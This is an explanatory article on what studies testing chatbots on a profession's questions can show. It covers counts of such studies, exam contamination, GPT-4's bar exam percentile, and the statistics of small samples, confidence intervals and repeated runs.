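# What studies that test chatbots on a profession's questions can and cannot show

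## What these studies are and how many there are

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Its developers train it on a very large amount of writing to predict what is likely to come next, then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A chatbot is a web page or app where a person can type a question to such a model and read its reply. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was the first chatbot of this kind to be widely used. Google's Gemini (first called Bard) and Anthropic's Claude followed within months.

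Chatbots will attempt an answer on almost any subject, so people who know a subject well soon began to check the answers. Doctors tried medical questions, lawyers tried legal ones, and teachers tried the exams they set their own students. Thousands of papers have resulted, and a great many follow the same plan, in which people from a discipline put questions from their field to one or more chatbots, grade the answers and report a score. This type of study has no settled name, but "chatbot audit" is a convenient one. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), a survey of thousands of papers that test language models, describes the typical one as "an off-the-shelf empirical probe of a named LLM on an applied task" (LLM stands for large language model).

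An audit differs from a benchmark, though it may borrow questions from one. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, often thousands, that AI researchers score automatically and reuse from one model to the next. An audit also differs from a trial, in which researchers compare people who do a task with a chatbot's help with people who do it without.

### One audit, from question to abstract

Suppose some urologists want to know whether a chatbot gives patients sound advice about kidney stones. This example is invented but typical. They write 30 questions like those they hear in the clinic, such as whether to cut out calcium, how much water to drink and when surgery is needed. One of them types the questions into the chatbot's web page one after another, each only once, and pastes the replies into a spreadsheet. Two specialists then grade every reply from 1 (wrong, possibly harmful) to 5 (correct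 and complete), with a national guideline for reference. The average grade is 4.2, and 25 of the 30 replies earn a 4 or a 5. The urologists identify the chatbot only as "ChatGPT" in their methods section, and conclude in the abstract that AI can give accurate information about kidney stones but should not replace a doctor.

Each of the 30 questions is an *item*, the general word for one question or case in a question set. An item could also be a multiple-choice question from a licensing exam, or a one-page description of a patient with the diagnosis left out. The *reference answer* is the answer the researchers count as correct. An exam comes with an official key, so grading a multiple-choice audit takes almost no judgement. The urologists have a guideline, but it probably covers some of their questions directly and others hardly at all. For those others, the reference answer is just what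 two specialists think.

The *prompt* is the exact text that reaches the model, and it is usually longer than the person typing realizes. It includes any instruction before the question, such as a request for plain language, and the hidden instructions that the company adds to its chatbot's conversations. If the urologist typed all 30 questions into a single conversation, the prompt for question 12 also included the first eleven questions and their replies. Starting a new conversation for each question would have avoided this, as would using the company's programming interface (the API), which lets a researcher send questions in bulk and control most of the surrounding text.

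A *run* is one submission of one prompt. A chatbot's wording normally depends partly on chance, so the same prompt can produce a good answer on one run and a poor one on the next. The urologists made one run per item, so if the reply about calcium scored a 2, they cannot tell whether the model usually gets the calcium question wrong or did so only that time.

It is also not obvious which model these studies tested, because "ChatGPT" is a product name and OpenAI changes the model behind it from time to time. To repeat a test, a later researcher would need the same *snapshot*, a fixed, dated build of a model. Even the product name and the date of the test may not identify the model. From mid-March 2023, paying ChatGPT subscribers could use GPT-4, while free users still got the older GPT-3.5.

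Settings can matter as much as the build. In *reasoning mode*, a model works through intermediate steps before it answers, which takes longer and tends to help on hard problems. *Tool access* lets a model do things besides write, such as search the web or run a calculation. In a test on kidney stones, a model with web search might find the guideline that the graders use as their reference answer, while a model without it has only what it retained from training.

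Real audits look much like this one. *The Accuracy and Capability of Artificial Intelligence Solutions in Health Care Examinations*, a 2024 review, covers 32 studies that tested language models on health-care exam questions. In 25 of them the model was ChatGPT, and 23 of those 25 described no prompt engineering, meaning deliberate work on the wording of the prompt. Those are early studies. For 2026, Gringras and Salahshoor sketch an imaginary composite study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, on written diagnostic cases, with no reasoning mode, tools or web search. The composite doesn't name the snapshot (the exact version of the model), and its abstract states that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". The urologists' study was favorable to its chatbot, but both studies test one model in one set-up and draw a conclusion about a whole technology, as do about half the abstracts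 in Gringras and Salahshoor's collection.

### How many there are in medicine

There are too many of these papers for anyone to read them all, so researchers have begun to count and sort them by machine. Three large *meta-studies*, which are studies whose data are other studies, appeared in 2026. Their estimates of the size of the literature differ, mostly because they counted different things.

Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) were the strictest in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*. They collected 12,894 records from PubMed, Embase and Scopus, three databases of scientific papers, and used the language model GPT-5 to pick out the evaluations of language models in clinical medicine. This gave them 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025, or a little over three a day.

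Chen and colleagues also checked GPT-5 against human reviewers. It accepted 91.1% of the papers that the humans accepted and rejected 92.1% of those that the humans rejected. If those rates held across all 12,894 records and nobody corrected the mistakes by hand, the 4,609 would contain about 3,930 papers that belong there and 680 that do not, while another 380 that belong would be missing. The right total would then be about 4,300. The reported total is therefore probably within 10% of the right one, since the two kinds of error partly cancel. But about one paper in seven inside the set could be there by mistake, which matters more for the percentages that people draw from it. In *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues are wary of using language models to review literature. They found that authors who do so report good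 performance but rarely use safeguards that anyone else can verify. It counts in favour of Chen and colleagues that they reported error rates.

Their count leaves out preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, and everything after September 2025. It is wider than the chatbot audit in one respect, because it includes 1,048 studies that used data from real patients, 19 of them randomised trials. The other 3,561 used exam-style tasks or simulated cases, as the urologists did. The urologists' 30 questions would not be unusually few, since at least a quarter of all the studies had samples smaller than 30.

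Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, counted 11,628 papers without using a language model. They searched PubMed for records that combined a technology term, such as "large language model", "ChatGPT" or "Claude", with a term from one of fourteen areas of medicine. They removed duplicates and kept every record with a usable date between January 2023 and June 2026, excluding nothing on judgement. The count therefore includes commentaries on ChatGPT in nursing schools and reviews of other people's tests, as well as tests of ChatGPT on nursing exams. They included all of these deliberately, because the mix of study types was one of the things they wanted to measure. The 11,628 are therefore papers about language models in medicine, whether or not they tested one.

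Bin Tareaf and colleagues used fixed text patterns to find the names of model families in titles and abstracts. Only 5,775 records, about half, yielded a model whose age they could work out. Some of the remaining papers did not test a model, and others named theirs only in the methods section, which the patterns did not search. The patterns can also produce false matches, because short names such as Gemini and Claude coincide with trial acronyms and other clinical terms. An audit of the eleven families most prone to this flagged 9.9% of their matches as doubtful, which is only 2% of all the records.

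What their method does well is show growth, because a fixed rule treats every quarter alike. They found 52 records for the first quarter of 2023 and 2,346 for the second quarter of 2026, a 45-fold increase. The ratio owes something to a very thin opening quarter. The curve that they fitted to all fourteen quarters rises by 27% a quarter, which still doubles the output in under nine months. Papers on medical question answering, the area closest to the chatbot audit, grew more slowly than any other, at 17.5% a quarter, and even that nearly doubles them every year. (The models in these papers got older over the same period, from about four months at publication to about eighteen.)

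Growth also accounts for much of the difference between 4,609 and 11,628. Bin Tareaf and colleagues covered nine more months, which were the busiest nine. If the two quarters before the last one followed the fitted curve, roughly 5,600 of their records came from October 2025 to June 2026, leaving about 6,000 for the years that Chen and colleagues covered. Reviews and commentaries could easily account for the rest of the difference.

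### Beyond medicine

Of the three teams, only Gringras and Salahshoor looked outside medicine. They searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work in all fields, for papers from January 2022 to the start of April 2026 that matched terms such as "large language model", "GPT" or "Gemini". Their two searches found 112,303 records in total. They then used a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to screen the titles and abstracts, keeping papers that tested at least one named, publicly released model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. Of the 18,574 papers kept, 8,775 were from 2025 and 3,868 were from the first months of 2026.

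The rule is broader than the definition of a chatbot audit because it includes both computer scientists who run a benchmark and urologists who grade replies by hand.

The software may also not have applied it consistently. Gringras and Salahshoor gave 150 of the papers to two other models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, with the same instructions. They measured how often the models agreed on what to include using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.41 for DeepSeek's model and Claude and about 0.63 for each of the other two pairs, all below the minimum of 0.65 set in advance. Kappa tends to be low when nearly every case is a yes, and these papers had already passed one screening, so the models may have disagreed less than these figures suggest. Gringras and Salahshoor also read 450 papers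 that an earlier screening model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, had let through, and kept 231 after settling their differences. That proportion can't be applied to the 18,574, because a different model made the final selection and the 450 came in equal numbers from five fields. But it does make it likely that a fair share of the 18,574 are borderline.

The search also missed papers. It relied on terms such as "ChatGPT" or "LLM", so it would not find a paper whose title and abstract mention only "a conversational assistant". To estimate how many it missed, the researchers took two of OpenAlex's topic labels, one for language technology and one for AI in health care, and found 132,899 articles and preprints from 2023 onward that the search had not picked up. They screened a random sample of 9,379 of these and found that 336 (3.58%) evaluated a language model. At that rate, the search missed about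 4,760 papers in the whole pool. It had found 7,138 papers under the same two labels, or about 60% of the estimated total of 11,900.

The 60% applies only to those two topics, and nobody knows the figure for law or education. Gringras and Salahshoor classified 6,108 of their papers as medical. If their search found the same share of papers across all of medicine, the true number would be around 10,000, minus any papers they included by mistake. So probably between 5,000 and 10,000 medical papers had tested a language model by the spring of 2026. A more exact number would depend on how one defines a test.

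The authors had only the title and abstract for most of these papers. They could retrieve the full text of 4,766, about a quarter. Half of those are in medicine, compared with 28% of the papers they could not retrieve, so they are not a random sample. This limits what the authors can establish about details that appear only in a methods section, such as the wording of the prompt or the date of the test.

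Law, education and scientific reasoning together have 3,470 papers, a little over half the medical total. In one tally of 3,052 papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could check, 84 were on law. Judging by the percentages they give, the whole collection has roughly 2,000 papers on coding, and about 7,000 more cover all other subjects. Some of the gap between medicine and the other fields may come from the method. Gringras and Salahshoor point out that specialised indexes, such as ERIC for education, cover their own fields more thoroughly than OpenAlex, which they used so that the five fields would be comparable. They also left out papers in languages other than English, and work without peer review unless its authors had posted it on one of three preprint servers. The peer-review rule may have lowered the count for law in particular, since students edit most American law reviews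 and few of those reviews use peer review.

None of the three meta-studies gives a separate count for economics. If Gringras and Salahshoor's search found a paper testing a chatbot on a university microeconomics exam, the paper would fall under education or the residual group, and readers couldn't identify it from the published totals.

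## Where the questions come from

The urologists in the kidney-stone example wrote their own questions. They could also have taken them from a urology board exam or from messages that patients had sent to the clinic. Nearly every audit takes its questions from an exam bank, invented cases or records of real work. Among the medical studies that Chen and colleagues counted, 1,704 (37%) used exam-style tasks, 1,857 (40%) used simulated scenarios and 1,048 (23%) used data from real patients. Comparable counts for law, economics or education are hard to find.

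### What a score on each can mean

Exams are the easiest source. They come with an official answer key, a pass mark and usually some information about how people did, so researchers can quickly compare a model's score with a human one. Interpreting the score is harder, because examiners write exams for people. Bar examiners leave most of a lawyer's work untested because they rely on law graduates having spent three years in law school, and a model has no equivalent background. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, adds that the main American bar exam covers general law rather than the law of any particular state, and that people sit it without their books, while a model has in effect memorized them.

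With invented cases, researchers can test things no exam covers, such as whether a chatbot sends a patient with a fever and a blocked kidney to hospital. But the person who writes the case knows the answer and tends to put in the facts that lead to it, while real patients leave things out. A good score therefore means that the model does well once someone competent has picked out the relevant facts, and picking them out is often the hard part of the job.

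Records of real work are the closest of the three sources to actual use because they keep the typos, the gaps and the questions that have no good answer. But the reference answer is often just what the doctor on duty did, and that doctor may have been wrong. Privacy rules tend to stop researchers from publishing the records, so outsiders can't check the grading.

A study in *Nature Medicine* tested the same systems on questions from three sources. According to heise online's *Medicine*, these were 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, 500 tasks from HealthBench (a set of open-ended medical conversations with marking criteria from physicians), and 100 anonymised queries that doctors at NYU Langone Health had typed into a GPT system. eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Google's Gemini came first on the exam questions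 with 97.4%, eight or nine points ahead of two specialised medical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate. On the HealthBench conversations, OpenAI's GPT came first with 88.0%, while Gemini scored 79.3% and the two medical tools scored 62.6% and 61.3%.

Gemini's 18-point drop from the exam to the conversations doesn't measure how much harder the conversations were, because the exam score is a share of questions and the conversation score is a share of marking criteria. But the models' ranking also changed, and the medical tools were much closer to the top on the exam than in the conversations. Across the wider literature, Chen and colleagues counted 1,046 comparisons between models and people. The models did better in 33% of them, and the results depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how much training the people had.

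### Why a list of questions is not a sample

The urologists' chatbot gave a good reply to 25 of 30 questions, or 83%. The same share of patients would get a good reply only if patients asked all 30 questions equally often. If the five poor replies were all about diet, and diet makes up 40% of what patients ask, 60% of patients would get a good reply. If the five were about rare kinds of surgery that account for 2% of questions, 98% would. The audit can't show which figure is right, because nobody counted how often patients ask each question. Writing 300 questions instead of 30 wouldn't fix this, and neither would a confidence interval, which is valid only if the questions were drawn at random.

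The wording of the questions can also affect the score. A specialist might write "Should patients with calcium oxalate stones restrict dietary calcium?" when the patient's daughter would type "dad had a kidney stone can he still have milk", and a model may handle one better than the other. The choice of topics can raise or lower the score too, depending on whether the authors favour textbook questions or ones they expect a chatbot to get wrong.

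Exam writers choose questions for reasons that have little to do with how often those questions come up in life. The Test of Understanding in College Economics, a standard American multiple-choice test, works best when the average student gets about half the answers right, because that spreads out the scores. Its writers therefore have reason to avoid questions that everyone can answer, even if the knowledge is useful.

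Some researchers have tried to start from the work itself. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) describes a set of tests whose developers first listed the tasks that clinicians do. Clinicians checked the list, which has five categories, including decision support, note writing and communication with patients. This helps with coverage, but the list doesn't show how often each task comes up. The 100 queries from NYU Langone are closer to a sample of real questions, but they are what doctors in one hospital system chose to ask a chatbot, and patients would ask other things.

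### GPT-4 and the bar exam

Probably the best-known exam result for a chatbot comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, released with the model on 14 March 2023. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, the licensing exam for lawyers in many American states, which OpenAI put "around the top 10% of test takers". GPT-3.5 had scored 213, in the bottom 10%. Three months earlier, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) had reported that GPT-3.5 beat random guessing on the multiple-choice part but did not reach a passing score. Lawyers soon read about the improvement in articles such as the ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*.

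*GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024), a separate paper by the researchers who ran the test, mainly examines whether the score was a pass. Martínez found the percentile in a footnote to an early draft, which cites a chart "generally available online". The body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles. The best-known unofficial charts come from Illinois, which used to release them for its own, similar exam. Its February 2019 chart does put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

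The trouble is who sits the exam in February. Most new graduates take it in July, and many of those who fail try again the following February. In February 2021, for instance, Illinois had 426 repeat takers and 284 first-timers. Half of the July candidates scored above about 282, against about 264 in February. Martínez recalculated GPT-4's percentile against other groups:

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
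|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| All first-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez had no chart for the last two rows, so he built one. He started from the average score of first-timers (287.6), assumed that their scores follow a bell curve, and calculated its width from New York's pass rate. On this curve, about 31% of first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark, and 62% score below GPT-4. So of every 100 first-timers, 69 pass, and GPT-4 outscores 31 of those 69, or 45%. The abstract gives the 48th percentile, which in Martínez's own conversion table corresponds to a score of 300. The 15th percentile for essays is the least reliable figure, because he counted anyone who scored below 135 on the essays as having failed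 the whole exam. He admits that this is implausible, since people do pass with one weak half.

Each row is a legitimate comparison, but "top 10% of test takers" sounds like a comparison with lawyers, and the last row is the relevant one for that. The percentile can also change with the prompt, even when the comparison group stays the same. When Martínez replaced a bare prompt with an elaborate one that included worked examples, GPT-4's multiple-choice result rose from the 48th to the 82nd percentile of those who passed.

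According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion, but their main claim, that GPT-4 passed the exam, holds either way. When he ran the multiple-choice part 50 times, GPT-4 got 75.6% right on average, compared with 75.7% in the original study. He trusted the essay score less, because the graders were some of the paper's own authors, had no official rubric and at first knew which answers came from the model. GPT-4 had 158 points from the multiple-choice half, so it needed only 115 from the essays to reach 273, Arizona's demanding pass mark. The graders gave it 140, so it would have failed only if they had been more than 25 points too generous. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and the models that replaced it would almost certainly do better on the same exam.

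### ChatGPT and the economics test

In *ChatGPT has Aced the Test of Understanding in College Economics*, Geerling, Mateer and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT both halves of the test in a single chat session on 8 February 2023. It answered 19 of the 30 microeconomics questions and 26 of the 30 macroeconomics questions correctly, which put it at the 91st and 99th percentiles among students at the end of an introductory course. One microeconomics question depended on an image that ChatGPT couldn't see, and the researchers marked a reply as wrong if it gave more than one answer.

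Nineteen out of 30 is 63%, which few teachers would call acing a test. The percentile is high because the students scored low, averaging 12.77 correct answers in microeconomics and 14.19 in macroeconomics after a full term, when blind guessing among four options would yield 7.5. This is roughly how the test is meant to work. The students also took the test much earlier, since *The Fourth Edition of the Test of Understanding of College Economics* (Walstad and Rebeck, 2008) presented that edition fifteen years before ChatGPT took it. The result supports Geerling and colleagues' worry that a student could hand in ChatGPT's answers to an unsupervised test and beat most of the class, but it is much weaker evidence of how well ChatGPT understood economics.

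Later models do better on this kind of material. In *ChatGPT as economics tutor*, Bröse, Spielmann and Tode (2026) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and o1-preview explain 56 economic concepts and answer 25 multiple-choice questions. The newer models were very accurate but still made some errors. The explanations were often narrow and the examples poor. The models also gave wrong answers as confidently as right ones, which makes the errors hard for a student to spot.

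Chatbots can score much lower on harder questions. For *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) wrote 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each requiring several steps of derivation and having one correct final answer. Thirty-eight models answered each version of each problem five times. On the plain versions, the average model was right 58.7% of the time, the best 83.4% and the weakest 27.4%. The models solved one problem on nearly every attempt and another on almost none. So in 2026 an economist could truthfully report either that chatbots are very accurate at economics or that they fail about two problems in five, depending on the choice of questions.

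The choice of people to compare with also matters. In *EconCausal* (2025), three economists each answered ten questions from each of three tasks. On the second task they got 21 of 30 right (70.0%), about level with the 68.9% average of the closed-source models (those whose developers keep the inner workings private). On the third they got 7 of 30 (23.3%), against 50.3% for the same models. Many of the questions lay outside the economists' subfields, so the result may reflect how specialised economists are more than how good the models were.

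### How test questions end up in training data

Most published exams also carry a risk of *contamination*, meaning that the model may have seen the questions before. This can happen without anyone intending it. For example, a student might post an exam question online to ask for help, and other people might add the answer and an explanation. If a developer includes that page in the training text, training makes the model more likely to give the answer on the page, even if the model can't recite the page itself. When a researcher later uses the question as a test, a correct reply might come from working out the answer or from having seen it, and the score is the same either way.

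Developers can check for contamination directly because they have the training data. For its exam tests of GPT-4, OpenAI took three random 50-character strings from each question and searched the training data for them. It found no matches for the bar exam, but it found matches for 39% of the questions on the LSAT, the admission test for law schools, and 19% of those in a medical self-assessment programme. GPT-4 got 73.0% of the 200 matched medical questions right and 75.1% of the other 880. On the LSAT, it scored 64% on the matched questions and 84% on the rest. OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect on its results.

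That is somewhat reassuring, but the search is crude. It would miss reworded questions. It also ignores the answers, so a match may only mean that the exam quotes a text widely available online. This is probably why it flagged 45 of the 55 multiple-choice questions in an English literature exam. The matched questions may also differ in difficulty from the others, which could hide an advantage from having seen them. Nobody outside the company can repeat the search, as *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) points out in its discussion of the bar exam.

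Outsiders have to judge from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on the test questions, for example by asking it to complete a question word for word. Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) point out in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* that this method detects only near-complete memorisation, and that some companies filter out replies that copy the training text.

They were more concerned with a second route, which runs through the researchers themselves. OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on conversations from the ChatGPT website, but not on text that came through its API. So a researcher who pasted test questions into the website was handing them over as possible training material, often with instructions on how to answer. Balloccu and colleagues found 255 papers on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from the first year of ChatGPT. They set aside 43 that had no proper evaluation, and of the other 212,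 90 (42%) had used the website. Those 90 papers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets. (Gringras and Salahshoor, who cite this work, describe all 255 papers as having used the ChatGPT interface, which overstates it.)

The 4.7 million is an estimate of what OpenAI could have trained on. We don't know how much it did train on. When a paper didn't mention taking a sample, Balloccu and colleagues assumed it had used the whole dataset, which may make the total too high. They counted only the largest amount when several papers had used different amounts of the same dataset, which may make the total too low. They also cite a finding that, after updates, ChatGPT did better on tests it had already been given. That fits with leakage, but a generally better model would also do better on those tests.

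Small audits are quite exposed to this second route. Balloccu and colleagues noticed that small case studies in particular often used the website because it was free. If the urologists write their own 30 questions, no model can have seen them in that form before the first test. But after the urologists type the questions into the website, or publish them with model answers in an appendix, a later model may have trained on them.

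One way around this is to keep the questions private, as Akimitsu did. He published his design and results but gives the 60 problems only to researchers who agree not to republish or train on them. Another is to keep making new questions. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical benchmark whose questions can be regenerated, and reports a trial of it on six frontier models.

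### What happens when the right answer disappears

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) altered 100 published questions from MedQA, a widely used collection of medical exam questions. They replaced the text of each correct option with "None of the other answers". In one item, the correct answer had been "Reassurance", so a model that works out the answer for itself should now choose "None of the other answers". A clinician checked that the remaining options were wrong, which left 68 usable items. Six models then answered both versions in March and April 2025, with a prompt to reason step by step.

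| Model | Right on original items | Right on altered items | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 (92.6%) | 57 (83.8%) | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 of 68 (95.6%) | 54 (79.4%) | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 of 68 (88.2%) | 42 (61.8%) | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 of 68 (92.6%) | 40 (58.8%) | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58 of 68 (85.3%) | 33 (48.5%) | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 of 68 (80.9%) | 29 (42.6%) | 38.2 |

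The article's text and its table assign the three middle drops in score to different models, so those rows are best read as a group. Every model scored lower on the altered questions. Each one answered the same 68 questions in both versions, so the altered set can't have covered harder medicine, and at least part of each original score must have depended on seeing the right option written out. An audit that treats a score of 85% on exam questions as a measure of a model's medical knowledge probably overestimates that knowledge.

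This doesn't prove that the models had memorised the questions. People also answer exam questions by recognising the right option in a list. Recognising one correct treatment is easier than being sure that several others are all wrong, so doctors might well lose points on the altered items too, but no doctors took them. Many medical questions also ask for the best option, and once that is removed, the second best can look defensible. This may be part of why 32 of the 100 altered items were left out of the final set.

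Bedi and colleagues argue that a system whose accuracy drops from 80% to 42% would be unreliable in clinics, where unusual cases are common. But the altered question describes the same patient with the same symptoms. It changes only the list of answer options, which clinicians don't have when they see real patients.

No model can have seen Akimitsu's problems in their current form. He made a second version of each problem by adding a passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but had no bearing on the answer. Accuracy fell by 12.3 points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. So a large fall in accuracy when someone alters a question isn't enough to show contamination.

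The two experiments gave different results for reasoning models. In Bedi and colleagues' test, the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least accuracy, while in Akimitsu's test, models that reason by default lost as much as the rest. The difference may come from how each test altered the questions. Working through a case step by step is a good way to find that the right option is missing, but it may not help when an added passage has already misled the model. To separate the effect of memory from other causes, a study would have to alter private and published questions of equal difficulty in the same way and check whether scores fall further on the published ones.

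## How many questions are asked, and what that number can show

A test needs enough questions as well as good ones, and at least a quarter of Chen and colleagues' clinical studies had samples under 30, which is too few. Sizes vary widely even within one specialty. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) covers 246 radiology papers from roughly the first two years of ChatGPT. The papers that put written questions to a model used between 3 and 1,633 questions. Those that tested models on radiology cases used a median of 134, and about two-thirds of them took their cases from public collections, which probably made it easier to gather that many.

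Samples are probably small partly because grading takes time. If a specialist needs three minutes per reply, 30 replies take an hour and a half and 300 take about two working days. Grading time doesn't justify a small sample when the questions come from an exam with an official answer key.

### The range around a score

Suppose a chatbot gets 24 of 30 questions right, or 80%. With another 30 questions on the same subject, it might have got 21 or 27. A *confidence interval* is a range that allows for this chance variation. Researchers usually give a 95% interval. If they repeated the test many times with new questions, 95 in 100 of the intervals they calculated should contain the true figure, which is the share the chatbot would get right across all the questions of that kind they could have asked.

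For a chatbot that gets 24 of 30 questions right, the Wilson interval, a good method for estimating the uncertainty, runs from about 63% to 90%. The result therefore fits a chatbot that fails more than one question in three or one that fails one in ten. With 240 right out of 300, the interval narrows to between 75% and 84%. Ten times as many questions make it only about three times as narrow, because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of questions.

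Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, the score plus or minus 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n the number of questions. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), a large-sample result, and works badly in small samples. For 29 right out of 30, the top of the range is 103%. For 30 out of 30, the range shrinks to a single point, which implies that the chatbot could never make a mistake, while Wilson's method gives 89% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 tests with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and checked how often each type of interval contained the true score. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson's method or a Bayesian one, both of which take a line or two of code.

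Intervals get much wider when a small sample is split by topic. *ChatGPT Responses in Hard Flaccid Syndrome*, an audit on a little-studied urological condition, had 16 questions, four on each of four topics. Each question was asked in two sessions, and the accuracy rating stayed the same for 100% of the questions on two topics and 75% on the other two. But 75% is three questions out of four, and the interval around it runs from 30% to 95%.

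A score needs no interval of this kind if it is used only to describe performance on the questions asked. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards agency, separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. For example, ChatGPT got 19 out of 30 on the microeconomics half of the college economics test. Another run might have produced a different score, but this one can be compared with the scores of students who answered the same 30 questions. If the score is used to estimate how much microeconomics ChatGPT knew, it has an interval from 46% to 78%. The urologists need the wide interval because they want to know about kidney-stone advice in general, not just the 30 questions they asked.

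### When nothing goes wrong

The urologists might also report that none of the 30 replies was dangerous. Under the *rule of three*, if something never happens in n tries, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 30 replies that is 10%. If one reply in ten were dangerous, the chance of 30 safe replies in a row would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. A rate much above 10% would therefore be unlikely to produce this result, but the result doesn't rule out lower rates.

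A chatbot that gives one dangerous reply in every 100 would give none in a 30-question audit about three times out of four. To put an upper limit of 1% on the rate of dangerous replies, the urologists would need about 300 replies, none of them dangerous. For a limit of 0.1%, they would need 3,000.

### Telling two models apart

Audits often compare chatbots, and a comparison needs more questions than a single score does. The *power* of a study is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. If one model is right 80% of the time, another is right 70% of the time, and each answers its own set of questions, the number of questions per model is roughly

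(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290.

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The gap in the denominator is squared, so halving it quadruples the number of questions needed. Large gaps take few questions to detect, and about 20 per model would be enough to distinguish one that answers 90% correctly from one that answers 50% correctly.

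With 30 questions each, the urologists would detect the gap between 80% and 70% only about one time in seven. Around these scores, the observed gap has to reach about 22 points, or seven questions, to be significant on a standard test, so a team that finds a significant difference will report a gap more than twice the real one.

Testing both models on the same questions reduces the number needed, because a hard question tends to be hard for both. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't help show which is better. Suppose the stronger model alone is right on 15% of questions and the weaker one alone on 5%. The gap is still 10 points, but the models disagree on just 20% of questions, compared with 38% if their mistakes were unrelated. The middle term of the formula falls from 0.37 to 0.19 (the 20% minus the square of the gap), and about 150 shared questions are enough.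 Researchers have to keep each model's result on every question and run a *paired* test, which compares the results question by question. A reader who sees only the two totals can't run this test.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024), a researcher at Anthropic, calculates that detecting a 3-point gap between two models at 80% power takes 969 questions, even when both models answer the same questions and there is no variation between runs. He concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. That advice is for developers comparing similar models, and an audit that only needs to tell a good chatbot from a poor one can use far fewer.

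### Why repeated runs are not new questions

Many audits submit each question several times, which is good practice because one run can mislead. But researchers make a mistake when they count the repeated runs as extra questions. Thirty questions asked five times each produce 150 answers, but if the chatbot gets a question about calcium wrong once, it will probably get it wrong again, and urologists learn little more from the second answer about what it knows about kidney stones.

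The *design effect* measures how much information is lost by repeating questions instead of asking new ones. It equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per question and ρ (rho) is the correlation between runs of the same question. ρ is 1 if every question gets the same grade on all its runs, and 0 if runs of the same question are no more alike than runs of different questions. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would carry the same information. With 30 questions, five runs of each and a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, so the 150 answers carry as much information as 150 / 4.2, or about 36, independent ones. The 120 extra answers add about as much information as six more questions would.

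The same arithmetic for other correlations shows how soon extra runs stop helping:

| Correlation between runs | 30 questions, 5 runs each | 30 questions, 30 runs each | Limit with endless runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 83 | 132 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 58 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 36 | 37 | 38 |
| 0.95 | 31 | 32 | 32 |

In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) trace the formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. They tested cultural values in language models by putting each of 225 scenarios to most models 30 times, at a setting where the answers hardly vary. They calculate that treating all 6,750 answers as independent would have made the standard error, from which the interval's width is calculated, about 5.5 times too small.

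The correlation differs a lot between studies. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* reports values from 0.82 to 0.95 for five models over two rounds. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, which put 40 questions about weight-loss surgery to seven chatbots, reports 0.21 to 0.59. A chatbot can perform consistently and still have a low correlation. In the surgery study, ChatGPT-3.5 earned the same grade twice on 38 of the 40 questions, but its correlation was only 0.59. This can happen when nearly all the grades are alike, because one or two changes can then lower the correlation a lot. Researchers can avoid guessing at ρ by following Miller's recommendation to average the runs for each question and calculate the interval from those averages.

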